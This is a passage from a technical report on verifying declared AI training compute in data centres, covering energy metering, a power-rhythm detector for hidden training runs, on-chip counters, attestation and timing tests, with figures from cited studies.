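Re-execution makes the largest difference of anything a verifier could check. By running the declared work again on its own hardware, the verifier can measure the energy the work needs instead of allowing for a wide range. Some error remains because the two sets of hardware are not identical. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an error of 0.05 pJ per operation, based on differences of 2–3% between A100s. With the 0.2 pJ error they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

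The verifier also has to know the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the voltage could have been different, and β stays at about 1 even with re-execution. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that chips could report their clock speed in a tamper-proof way, that facilities could lock it, or that an antenna could detect it, but they say none of these methods is ready for use. A verifier today would therefore gain very little from combining re-execution with a power meter.

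The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator did. For the language-model layer, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an existing model, in 8-bit form on real text. Both versions they tested used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

Excluding the cold chip reduces the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W, but overhead still accounts for about 70% of the final β of 0.059. If a trusted on-site sensor measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

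Even with every chip metered, a remainder of 34% in the coverage balance would be too large to rule out a 10^26 run on a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. A remainder of 5.9% would be small enough to rule out such a run on that fleet, but not on a fleet of a million. These comparisons assume that the single-chip values also apply to a whole fleet.

### Why the two results are compatible

An error of 10.4% and an uncertainty of 116% can both be right because they measure different things. The V100 test measured how far off an estimate typically is when the chips do ordinary training. All 88 configurations kept the chips busy and used random tokens and the same 16-bit number format, so the data values varied very little. The improvement from 10% to 1% in Enskat and Wiesner's results also came from fixing conditions, specifically number format and batch size.

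The two percentages also have different denominators: the run's own computation for the V100 error, and the chip's full computing capacity for β. For a run that uses 42% of capacity, an error of 10.4% is 4.4% of capacity. β also allows for a second, undeclared workload on the same chip, which the ordinary V100 tests did not include.

Estimating computation from power use could therefore help a verifier find honest mistakes. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and the calibrated estimate is 3 × 10^25, one of the figures is probably wrong, or the chips also did other work. If the two figures agree, the declaration is consistent with ordinary training, but the chips could still have done additional work.

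### How well the assumptions hold

A calibration error that left another 15 W per chip unexplained, about 5% of the 307 W that an A100 drew in Enskat and Wiesner's tests, would raise the highest value of β only from 1.16 to 1.20. But it would raise the lowest by about a third, from 0.059 to 0.078. Better meters therefore matter most to a verifier that has already settled the other questions.

Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the A100's own counter rather than an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter, and the 5% allowance they used comes from much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of more than 70 GPUs, found that the power readings of A100s and H100s cover only 25% of the running time. Power can be very different during the other 75%. Nobody has documented whether the energy counter has the same gap. In Enskat and Wiesner's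 tests on two other types of GPU, however, the chips' readings closely followed an external meter, apart from a constant difference for the rest of the computer.

An external sensor would avoid relying on the chip, but it has to measure power. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to an H200's power supply to identify the kind of work, but the probe recorded current, not power. A facility meter measures power, but the load from everything except the accelerators has to be subtracted. At Meta's site, a 10% error in that subtraction would come to about 96 W per accelerator.

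The value of 1.16 comes from one GPU model, the A100. Other A100s gave similar energy measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test a different model, and they offer no version of the formula for a whole facility. Adding up the values for each chip would not be enough, because the declared work may be spread unevenly and the table above shows that β depends on how busy each chip is. A meter that records only the total for a hall can't show whether every chip ran at 40% of capacity or some ran at 80% while the others were idle.

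The formula attributes part of the energy to the declared work, which assumes that this work really ran. If some of it didn't, that energy went to something else, and undeclared computation could exceed β. A power meter can't show whether the declared work ran, because the total energy may be the same either way. In the one-hour example, the operator declared 4.7 × 10^17 operations, and a verifier needs evidence from outside the power record that the chip performed them.

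## Recognising training in a power signal

Total energy is a poor guide to how many operations a chip performed, but second-to-second changes in its power draw can reveal what kind of work it was doing. If a verifier can use these changes to establish that a hall declared as serving users has not been training a model, it could remove that hall's capacity from the unexplained remainder in the coverage balance without counting operations.

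### Why training makes power rise and fall

The accelerators in a large training run work in step, which causes the power swings that Meta smooths out. Each processes its own share of a batch of text, and none can begin the next iteration until all have exchanged results and updated their copies of the model. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows power readings from one such job on racks of NVIDIA H100s. The chips draw close to their maximum power while computing and can drop close to idle power during the exchange. Across a whole site, the swing can reach tens of megawatts.

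The length of a training iteration determines how often power draw rises and falls. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use values from published measurements to model training at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). In their model, computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the rest.

Serving users rarely produces such a rhythm. Requests arrive at random times and differ in length, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate groups of servers also aren't synchronised, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 10,000 chips each vary by 200 W, their total power varies by 2 MW when they vary in step, but only by about 20 kW when they vary independently, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of chips.

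### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that needs only a power meter outside the computers. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, or line, in the spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. In real training the line moves. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. The detector therefore follows the line from moment to moment:

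1. It cuts a five-minute power record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides the strength of each bin by the median of all the bins in that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, the bin's contrast, is zero for a typical bin and high for a bin that contains a line.
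4. It picks one bin in each frame to form a path with the highest possible score:

Score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

Moving by one bin lowers a path's score by one point, which is as much as a bin 2.7 times as strong as the median adds in one frame. A path can therefore follow a strong line as it drifts and still score well, but jumping between random peaks adds little to its score. There are 23^36 possible paths, and a standard procedure called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed the approach from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

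The detector reports training if the score exceeds a threshold of about 0.91, set so that 1% of simulated records without a large training run would exceed it. In one simulated record of serving, the best path scored 0.73.

Some errors that distort energy accounting have no effect here. A constant load, such as lighting, adds no periodic signal, so nobody has to estimate and subtract it. A meter that reads 11% too high, as Summit's server sensors did, raises every bin in step 3 by the same factor, and that factor cancels out.

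Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 simulated records with a large training run and 200 in which serving replaced that run. The large run accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those that drifted by 0.4 Hz.

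The large job also doesn't need to draw most of the metered power. The detector still found every run when the job's share fell to 20%, although other training and fine-tuning jobs, not serving, used the rest.

### The slowest meter that works

A meter has to sample often enough to follow the rise and fall in power, and average each sample over a short enough period that the changes aren't smoothed out. Kimpson and colleagues found that the detector needs at least two samples per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

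| Samples per second | Averaging time | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | none | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 0.5 | none | no better than chance |

The limit on averaging follows from a standard formula. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the share of a swing at frequency f that survives is:

Surviving share = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

A one-second average of a one-second rhythm always includes one complete rise and fall, so every reading is the same and the rhythm disappears.

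| Frequency of the rhythm | Averaged over 0.5 seconds | Over 1 second | Over 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% | 3% |
| 1 Hz | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% | 9% |
| 0.17 Hz | 99% | 95% | 16% |

The limit of two samples per second depends on a side effect of slow sampling. At that rate, samples can represent frequencies only up to 1 Hz, and a faster rhythm appears at a false, lower frequency. A 1.3 Hz rhythm, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz, where the detector can still find it because detection doesn't require the true frequency. But many meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 samples per second.

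False frequencies have appeared in real measurements. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings at a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas in 2024. An instrument reporting 30 times a second measured them at 7.5 Hz and 25 MW, but a faster recorder measured them at 23 Hz and 50 MW.

Meta's telemetry doesn't meet the specification. The rack readings that Ardestani and colleagues describe are one-second averages, logged every few seconds. Readings three seconds apart can't capture anything faster than 0.17 Hz, which is below the detector's whole search band. An ordinary energy-management meter may therefore be unsuitable even if it measures total energy perfectly. The hardware may not be the obstacle, because the racks' metering chips send ten readings a second before the averaging, but the operator controls them.

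Grid companies already own suitable instruments. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the companies' ordinary control systems update only every 1–5 seconds, but many transmission companies have installed phasor measurement units, which report 30 to 120 times a second and are reliable for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz. That range includes the detector's whole search band. ESIG, a grid-industry group, has called for high-resolution metering at large facilities, not just on the lines that feed them. A verifier could share such a meter with the grid company instead of relying on the operator's readings.

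### Runs with a slower rhythm

Choukse and colleagues describe power swings during training that range from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iterations of one to ten seconds for language-model training on H100s.

At full speed, Apertus's 70B model took about 24 minutes for 250 steps, or 5.8 seconds per step, so its main rhythm would have been 0.17 Hz. This is below the detector's search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. The detector might still find weaker lines at multiples of that frequency, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test runs this slow. They note that a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

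Slower power swings are also easier to meter. One-second averages preserve 95% of a swing at 0.17 Hz, so Meta's rack readings would be fast enough for a run like Apertus if the monitoring system logged them every second or two. A verifier would need to know how long a large run's iterations are likely to take on the machines in question before choosing its meters.

### When operators smooth the power

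Operators have good reasons to remove these swings, and grid companies increasingly require them to. The American Transmission Company limits oscillations faster than 0.1 Hz to 25 MW from peak to trough, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* estimates that 100,000 H100s training together would swing by 67 MW, so their operator would have to remove almost two thirds of the swing to meet that limit.

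The detector may still work when power swings are only partly smoothed. In the simulations, halving the swing around the training rhythm reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of it at 1.0–1.2 Hz reduced detection to 45–63%. But Meta removed the training swings completely by running dummy calculations.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth power. The first is software that runs dummy calculations, as at Meta. The second is a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 that keeps the chip's power draw above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's limit, this added 10.5% to the energy used. The third is batteries or other energy storage in the racks, which charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with one of the methods on the chip.

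If the operator uses storage to smooth the load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter either between the storage and the accelerators, where it would measure the load before smoothing, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too, which takes the verifier further into the operator's equipment.

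Moving the meter would not help much against the other two methods, dummy calculations and a power floor. Both make the accelerators draw extra power, so the rise and fall is already missing where electricity enters the chip. Smoothing on the chip could therefore make a facility-power detector useless even at a site whose operator has nothing to hide. The verifier would need a different signal, or an agreement on when the operator may use smoothing.

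### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day in a hall with no training. The chance of at least one would be 94% if the windows were independent. A verifier with a meter on each of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's site would get about 170 false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run and calculate p, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. Each p becomes a multiplier:

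Multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier keeps a running product of the windows' multipliers and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1,000. A window in the top 1% has a multiplier of 5, and a typical window has one of about 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a multiplier of about 35, so two of these in a row are enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. Without training, the multiplier averages 1, and the product has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. For 60 switchboards, the chance of even one false alarm over the whole monitoring period is at most 6%.

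The method also catches runs that the detector misses in most individual windows. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. The detector found at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. They later added a harder case, in which the detector missed 73% of windows. By combining windows, the method flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

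The other 13% went unnoticed for the whole day, and most of them would probably have escaped this test indefinitely. However, disguised training needed more compute to reach the same result. In an experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, it took 93% more, or 81% more after the experimenters retuned the training settings. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model. If it were, disguising a 10^26 FLOP run would raise its share of the 100,000-accelerator fleet's capacity over 90 days from 12.9% to about 25%. With perfect records, the coverage needed to exclude the run would fall from 87% to about 75%. A power detector and a compute balance are therefore more useful together, because a run that is harder to recognise from its power signal may be easier to find in the compute accounts.

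As with meter errors, combining windows helps only if false alarms in different windows are independent. If a harmless machine in the hall produces a regular rhythm for weeks, every window will score highly and the product will soon pass 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier should calibrate the test with records from the same facility. It would need records from periods when it knew no large run was taking place.

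### Measuring at a single chip

Power readings from just outside the accelerator contain much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million samples per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, during training and serving, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

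The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the model's parameters. The current dips because an update mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. The signal comes from within one chip, so the probe doesn't depend on thousands of chips working in sync, but it must be recording when an update happens. Every training recording in the test contained at least one update, but a five-second recording of a run with 5.8-second steps, like those of Apertus, could contain none.

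Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four kinds of disguise, which slowed training by 28–69%. When they trained the classifier on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases and 48–88% in the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule for recognising the update raised the 48–88% to at least 98%.

Kimpson used the same type of probe, also on a single H200, but recorded the declared work first, then looked for anything that differed from it, so the method needs no examples of hidden training. It checks continuously and raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows look unusual. During a day of testing, it found all 188 periods of training hidden within serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

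The result depends on the quality of the first recording. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the chip's idle time, so the verifier would notice the mistake. A corrupted recording can be worse, because the monitor may miss training and raise no alarms. Kimpson suggests running a known training job on the chip to check that the monitor responds, though this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

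Both probes need access to the inside of the server, and Meta's site would need 83,000 probes, compared with 60 meters for its main switchboards. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, those probes would raise more than 9,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could instead put probes in a random sample of servers, provided the operator didn't know which ones. As in the earlier inspection example, sampling 34 of 12,500 servers would give a 99% chance of including part of a run on 12,900 accelerators. The 272 chips in those servers would still raise about 30 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to combine evidence over longer periods here too.

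### What a training-like signal can establish

All the facility-level results come from simulation. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements and say that its output resembles public power records, but they could not compare it with confidential data from large sites. The model of serving is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from descriptions of how serving software works and have not checked it against a real site. If the power draw of real serving is more rhythmic than the model's, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. They lacked the equipment to test the detector on real training across many GPUs with an external meter, but plan to do so.

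Loads other than training can also draw power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a cycling power controller, a regular stream of user requests and a repeated non-AI calculation. They gave the verifier three classifiers that used more information than the basic score, but all three misclassified each load as training at least 97% of the time. Some ordinary AI work, such as running a model over a large collection of documents in regular batches, could cause the same problem.

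A case in Virginia shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a real rhythm. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at the utility Dominion Energy, investigated power swings at a substation that supplies a data centre. The swings looked like grid instability because they were noticed after a nearby line failed, but longer records showed that the data centre's load was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the frequency at about 0.40 Hz and treats the case as an example of AI training. However, Chatterjee and colleagues cite Dominion for oscillations caused by power electronics in conventional data centres.

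One of the five simulated loads carried out every step of training and then discarded the result. Its power record was identical to that of real training, so no meter could distinguish them. An operator might use such a program to overstate a run, though it would be no use for hiding one. A rhythm in the power record therefore can't confirm that a declared run produced a model.

The detector can also miss training that isn't synchronous. Developers can let chips update the model without waiting for each other, which avoids the power swings but can make training less accurate. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to look for less synchronous methods to reduce strain on the grid, so the signal could weaken even if no developer is trying to hide training. Reinforcement learning may be hard to recognise too, since much of its computation generates text, as serving a model to users does.

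Detection is most informative in halls where the operator has declared no training. If the operator is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, the detector will find those jobs too, and the verifier will have to work out which job produced each line.

Correctly detecting training does not show how much compute it used. The size of the power swing depends on the energy per operation as well as the number of operations, so it has the same weakness as total energy. The duration is more useful because it sets an upper limit on compute. If a switchboard supplies 1,400 accelerators that can each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second, and the rhythm lasts 30 days, those accelerators can perform at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need at least 28 such switchboards for the same 30 days. If the power through those switchboards rose and fell together and their rhythms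 drifted in the same way, their accelerators would probably be working on the same job, although Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether switchboards can be compared this way.

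## What counters on the chip add

A meter on one of the main switchboards at Meta's site covers about 1,400 accelerators, so it can't show which of them were training a model. Each accelerator measures its own activity, and the operator can collect these readings from every chip without installing new hardware. Some readings help a verifier estimate the amount of computation, and others help identify the kind of work.

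| Reading | What it measures | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are working | Amount of computation |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Amount, together with arithmetic activity |
| Power and energy | Electricity the chip draws | Amount, roughly; changes over time help to identify the kind of work |
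| Busy time | Share of time in which any program is running on the chip | Hours of use |
| Memory use | Space occupied and how often the chip reads or writes | Kind of work |
| Data transfer | Traffic between the chip and the rest of the server | Kind of work |
| Temperature | Heat, which follows power with a delay | Kind of work, indirectly |

NVIDIA's software reports busy time as "GPU utilisation", but a chip can be busy all day and use only a small part of its rated peak. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) covers four weeks of monitoring on 52 servers with four H100s each. In that study, a newer version of the utilisation reading, based on hardware counters, followed the chips' energy use more closely than the standard one, which relies on periodic samples.

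### Counting operations

Arithmetic activity can supply the independent value for utilisation that an estimate from chips and hours needs. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, use this formula:

Share of peak used = arithmetic activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If an H100's matrix units are active in 40% of cycles and the chip runs at 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of the 1,830 MHz maximum for those units, the chip is using 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of its peak. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This calculation ignores the chip's other arithmetic units, but matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical language-model layer.

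The counter registers activity the same way for every number format, so the verifier must learn the format from another source. If the H100 in the example was using 8-bit numbers, it did twice as many operations. On a GB200, the same reading could mean four times as many operations in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect during a training run on 6,144 GB200s. When the team switched from mixed formats to 16-bit only, the chips did about the same number of operations per second, but that was a larger share of their peak rate.

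The counter measures hardware operations, so it includes wasted work. Chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding added 2–3% to the operations on average and at most about 9%. After correcting for padding, Pedersen and colleagues estimated utilisation to within 2 percentage points in at least 95% of tests on every combination of chip and format. The tests used only matrix multiplications with known dimensions.

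Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the utilisation reported for 608 real training jobs and found an average difference of 6.2 percentage points. For jobs on 768 or more chips, the average was below 5 points. Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the reports. For one job on 288 H100s, the reported utilisation was 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The training software had overestimated the model's operations about threefold because its formula did not fit the model's design. The corrected figure was 18%.

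The compute measured by the counters was then 1.39 times the reported amount. Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory would account for a ratio of 1.33, so a gap of this size does not necessarily mean that the chips did undeclared work.

Counters can also extend coverage. When NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported utilisation, because developers had to add the calculation to each training program. The hardware counters work for any program, but they must be collected frequently because the arithmetic counter averages over at most 30 seconds.

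If every chip's estimate were wrong by 2 percentage points in the same direction, the fleet total would be off by 2% of peak capacity. With an error that size, monitors could still rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, provided that declared work explains the rest. They could not rule it out in a fleet of a million, where such a run needs only 1.3% of capacity.

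### How accurate the power sensors are

Power readings are a weaker guide to the number of operations, but they are available on almost every accelerator. *Part-time Power Measurements* found that the A100's readings cover only 25 milliseconds in every 100. On the H100, coverage depends on which reading the software requests. The "instant" reading also covers 25 milliseconds, while the default reading averages power over one second. On the GH200, the chip used to train Apertus, readings covered only 20 milliseconds in every 100, and the "instant" reading also included the power used by the CPU in the same module.

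The gap matters most when a workload repeats in time with the sensor. In a test where the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors on an A100 had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting short delays, so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. Across nine ordinary programs, simply adding up the readings gave an average energy error of 39%, and a more careful procedure reduced it to 5%. The remaining error came mainly from small differences between the sensors' electrical components. It was roughly proportional to power, whereas NVIDIA documented a fixed margin of 5 watts.

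Long runs are easier to measure. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) compared an H100's readings with those of a calibrated external meter while training 500 small image models. The correlation was 0.99 over whole training runs but only 0.64 for single passes through the data, which took about 12 seconds. The main problem was a command-line tool that often failed to collect enough samples. When the team read the same sensor through NVIDIA's programming library, the correlation was 0.99 even for single passes. A sensor that always read 5% too high could have the same correlation, so a verifier would also need to calibrate it.

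The 2023 tests went no further than the H100 generation, so they don't show how the newer GB200 behaves. Even for older chips, researchers disagree about the cumulative energy counter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to the power reading, whose one-second average hides short events. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) applies the 25% finding to the energy counter too and warns against using it without a controlled procedure. For AMD's accelerators, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the energy counters update within milliseconds, but the average power reading takes a few seconds to reflect a sudden change.

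*PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring device, reports that NVIDIA's built-in readings refresh about ten times a second, which is fast enough for the training detector described earlier. The default reading is averaged over one second, which is too long for the detector, so a verifier should not rely on it.

Even accurate readings include the power that chips use for smoothing, which NVIDIA also offers on its newer GB300.

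### Telling training from other work

The V100 experiment described earlier used telemetry to estimate the number of operations. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry to identify the kind of work a chip was doing. They chose nine signals that NVIDIA chips report without slowing down, none of which measures arithmetic activity: busy time, memory activity, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data transfer in each direction.

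They read these signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The chips trained a model in 867 runs and used an existing one in 352. In the other 185, they sat idle or did other work, such as scientific computing or video processing.

The classifier examines 30 seconds of readings at a time. It calculates 166 features, including the average and variability of each signal, whether patterns repeat, and how quickly memory use levels off. It combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the recording through a series of yes-or-no tests. The classifier needs the changes over time because the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't reliably separate training from other work. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a ratio within the range for training.

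| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearly all runs, including disguised training | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false-alarm rate |
| Ordinary work on a GPU model absent from the classifier's training data | Over 99% accuracy |
| Disguises of a kind the classifier had learned from | 100% detected |
| Disguises of an unfamiliar kind | 95.2% detected on average |
| Unfamiliar disguises designed with access to an earlier classifier | 43–87% detected |

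The average of 95.2% excludes the disguises in the last row. Including them lowers it to 92.2%. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on such disguises, it missed up to 94% of the training in the hardest cases. A verifier would therefore need to keep the classifier secret and update it regularly.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is also high for a large fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the classifier would flag nearly all of the 12,900 used in the earlier run, along with about 2,700 doing other work. In a fleet of a million, it would wrongly flag about 30,000, more than twice the number in the run. The verifier could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms but would then miss more training. As with the power detector, combining readings over time would help only if the false alarms were independent.

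Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can't hide the energy use of training indefinitely, because training requires about three times as much computation per token as using the model. This constraint is real, but a verifier would need to know how many tokens the chips processed to apply it, and none of the nine signals records that.

The largest machine they tested was a single server with eight chips. They detected disguised training across several chips at least 99.6% of the time, and they expect larger runs to be distinctive because the chips have to exchange so much data. But a frontier run connects thousands of servers through a network, whose traffic and delays differ from those inside one server, so these results can't establish the error rates for such a cluster.

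The false-alarm rate could also differ in a commercial data centre. The experiments left out services that answer many users at once, which are a large part of what such data centres run. They used only about 117 GPU-hours in total, which 100,000 accelerators would use in about four seconds.

### Who controls the readings

The classifier's accuracy depends on genuine readings. Counter readings reach a monitoring system through software on the server, and even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with enough control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

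This is less of a problem when a cloud provider monitors its customers. A customer that controls only its own programs can disguise the work but can't change the counters the provider reads. The provider could use such a classifier today, though its error rates on large clusters are still unknown.

An operator that reports on its own data centre controls the whole measurement chain, so Rahman and Tajdari say three protections are needed. The operator must be unable to alter the readings between the chip and the monitoring program. The chip must sign each reading, with a safeguard against resending old readings. The verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. The electrical current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reached a similar accuracy without relying on this software, but someone has to install it inside the server.

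### Shavit's proposal and the parts that exist

The idea of a chip record that the owner can't secretly alter goes back to the weight fingerprints that Shavit proposed in 2023. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory and compute a hash, a short code that in practice matches only those exact weights. The firmware would store the hash where only it could write, or sign it and send it to the verifier. The operator would keep the weights. If an inspector later found the hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that led to them. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could temporarily load a different model.

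**Protected firmware** is partly available. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that, with secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware and the chip checks the signature against a key in read-only memory before running it. NVIDIA already signs its firmware, and Shavit notes that the company used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some GPUs. But Monfared and colleagues say that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their use, so firmware that records fingerprints for a verifier is still only a proposal. NVIDIA's firmware is also closed-source, so outsiders depend on the manufacturer. That could be a serious obstacle between rival states, because a manufacturer might help an operator in its own country disable the logging.

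**Attestation** is a signed report from a chip about its own state. The chip hashes its firmware and other software, then signs the results with a private key that is meant to stay in the hardware. Anyone who extracts the key can forge reports. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* says that processors, GPUs and network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have current security updates. This could help a verifier check the operator's inventory of chips. But a report of which software a chip is running doesn't show how much work the chip has done.

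**Confidential computing** protects a program inside an isolated part of the hardware and lets an outsider verify which code is running there. A verifier could use it to check that the approved monitoring program was running. NVIDIA introduced a version on the H100, but its documentation excludes advanced physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues also cite researchers who broke this kind of protection at low cost. These weaknesses are a particular concern here because the party under inspection owns the hardware and can work on it in private.

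Aarne describes the available tools as a patchwork. A verifier would need them to cover every relevant device in a data centre, and would also need secure cameras and controls on who can enter. Aarne says this requires further research and precise technical standards, without which governments can't mandate the technology or easily refer to it in an agreement.

Shavit's inspections could also reveal physical attacks, because most ways of altering a chip leave damage, and special packaging could make the damage easier to see. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the operator could remove the storage drives from its servers and send the servers to a neutral site. Inspections would not help with older chips that lack the necessary security features. Shavit warned that many of the hundreds of thousands already sold might be impossible to upgrade, and the verifier would have to count those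 as unmonitored capacity.

Another problem in 2023 was deciding which chips had to save fingerprints, since the same accelerators also run climate models and other scientific programs. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these programs from training and expected some chips to be exempt. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier makes progress on this problem, but it needs protected counters too.

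### Tests that do not trust the chip

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that would still be useful if the operator had altered both the server and the chip. They send the chip a problem, check the answer and measure how long the chip takes. A chip that is busy with other work should answer more slowly.

The experiments used four kinds of problem. The first requires a search through many possible answers and uses the chip's memory heavily. The second consists of steps that the chip must do in order. The third uses matrix multiplication, so it competes directly with AI work. The fourth tests whether the chip's memory is free. The verifier fills much of the memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives late.

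On an H100 holding 60 GB of this data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data, which caused a visible delay. Smaller models also slowed the answers to the other three kinds of problem.

These are early experiments on individual chips, an H100 and an older T4. The language models they ran were answering prompts, so the results show that a chip is occupied but don't identify training. Monfared and colleagues gave no false-alarm or detection rates, and they describe the results as indicators, not proof. The first three kinds of test run continuously, use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses little power, but it takes up 60 GB, most of an H100's memory.

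Such tests may be most useful for chips that an operator says are idle. A verifier could fill most of a chip's memory with the random data without interrupting any declared work, and repeated quick responses would be evidence that no other work was using that memory.

### Which chips worked, when and on what

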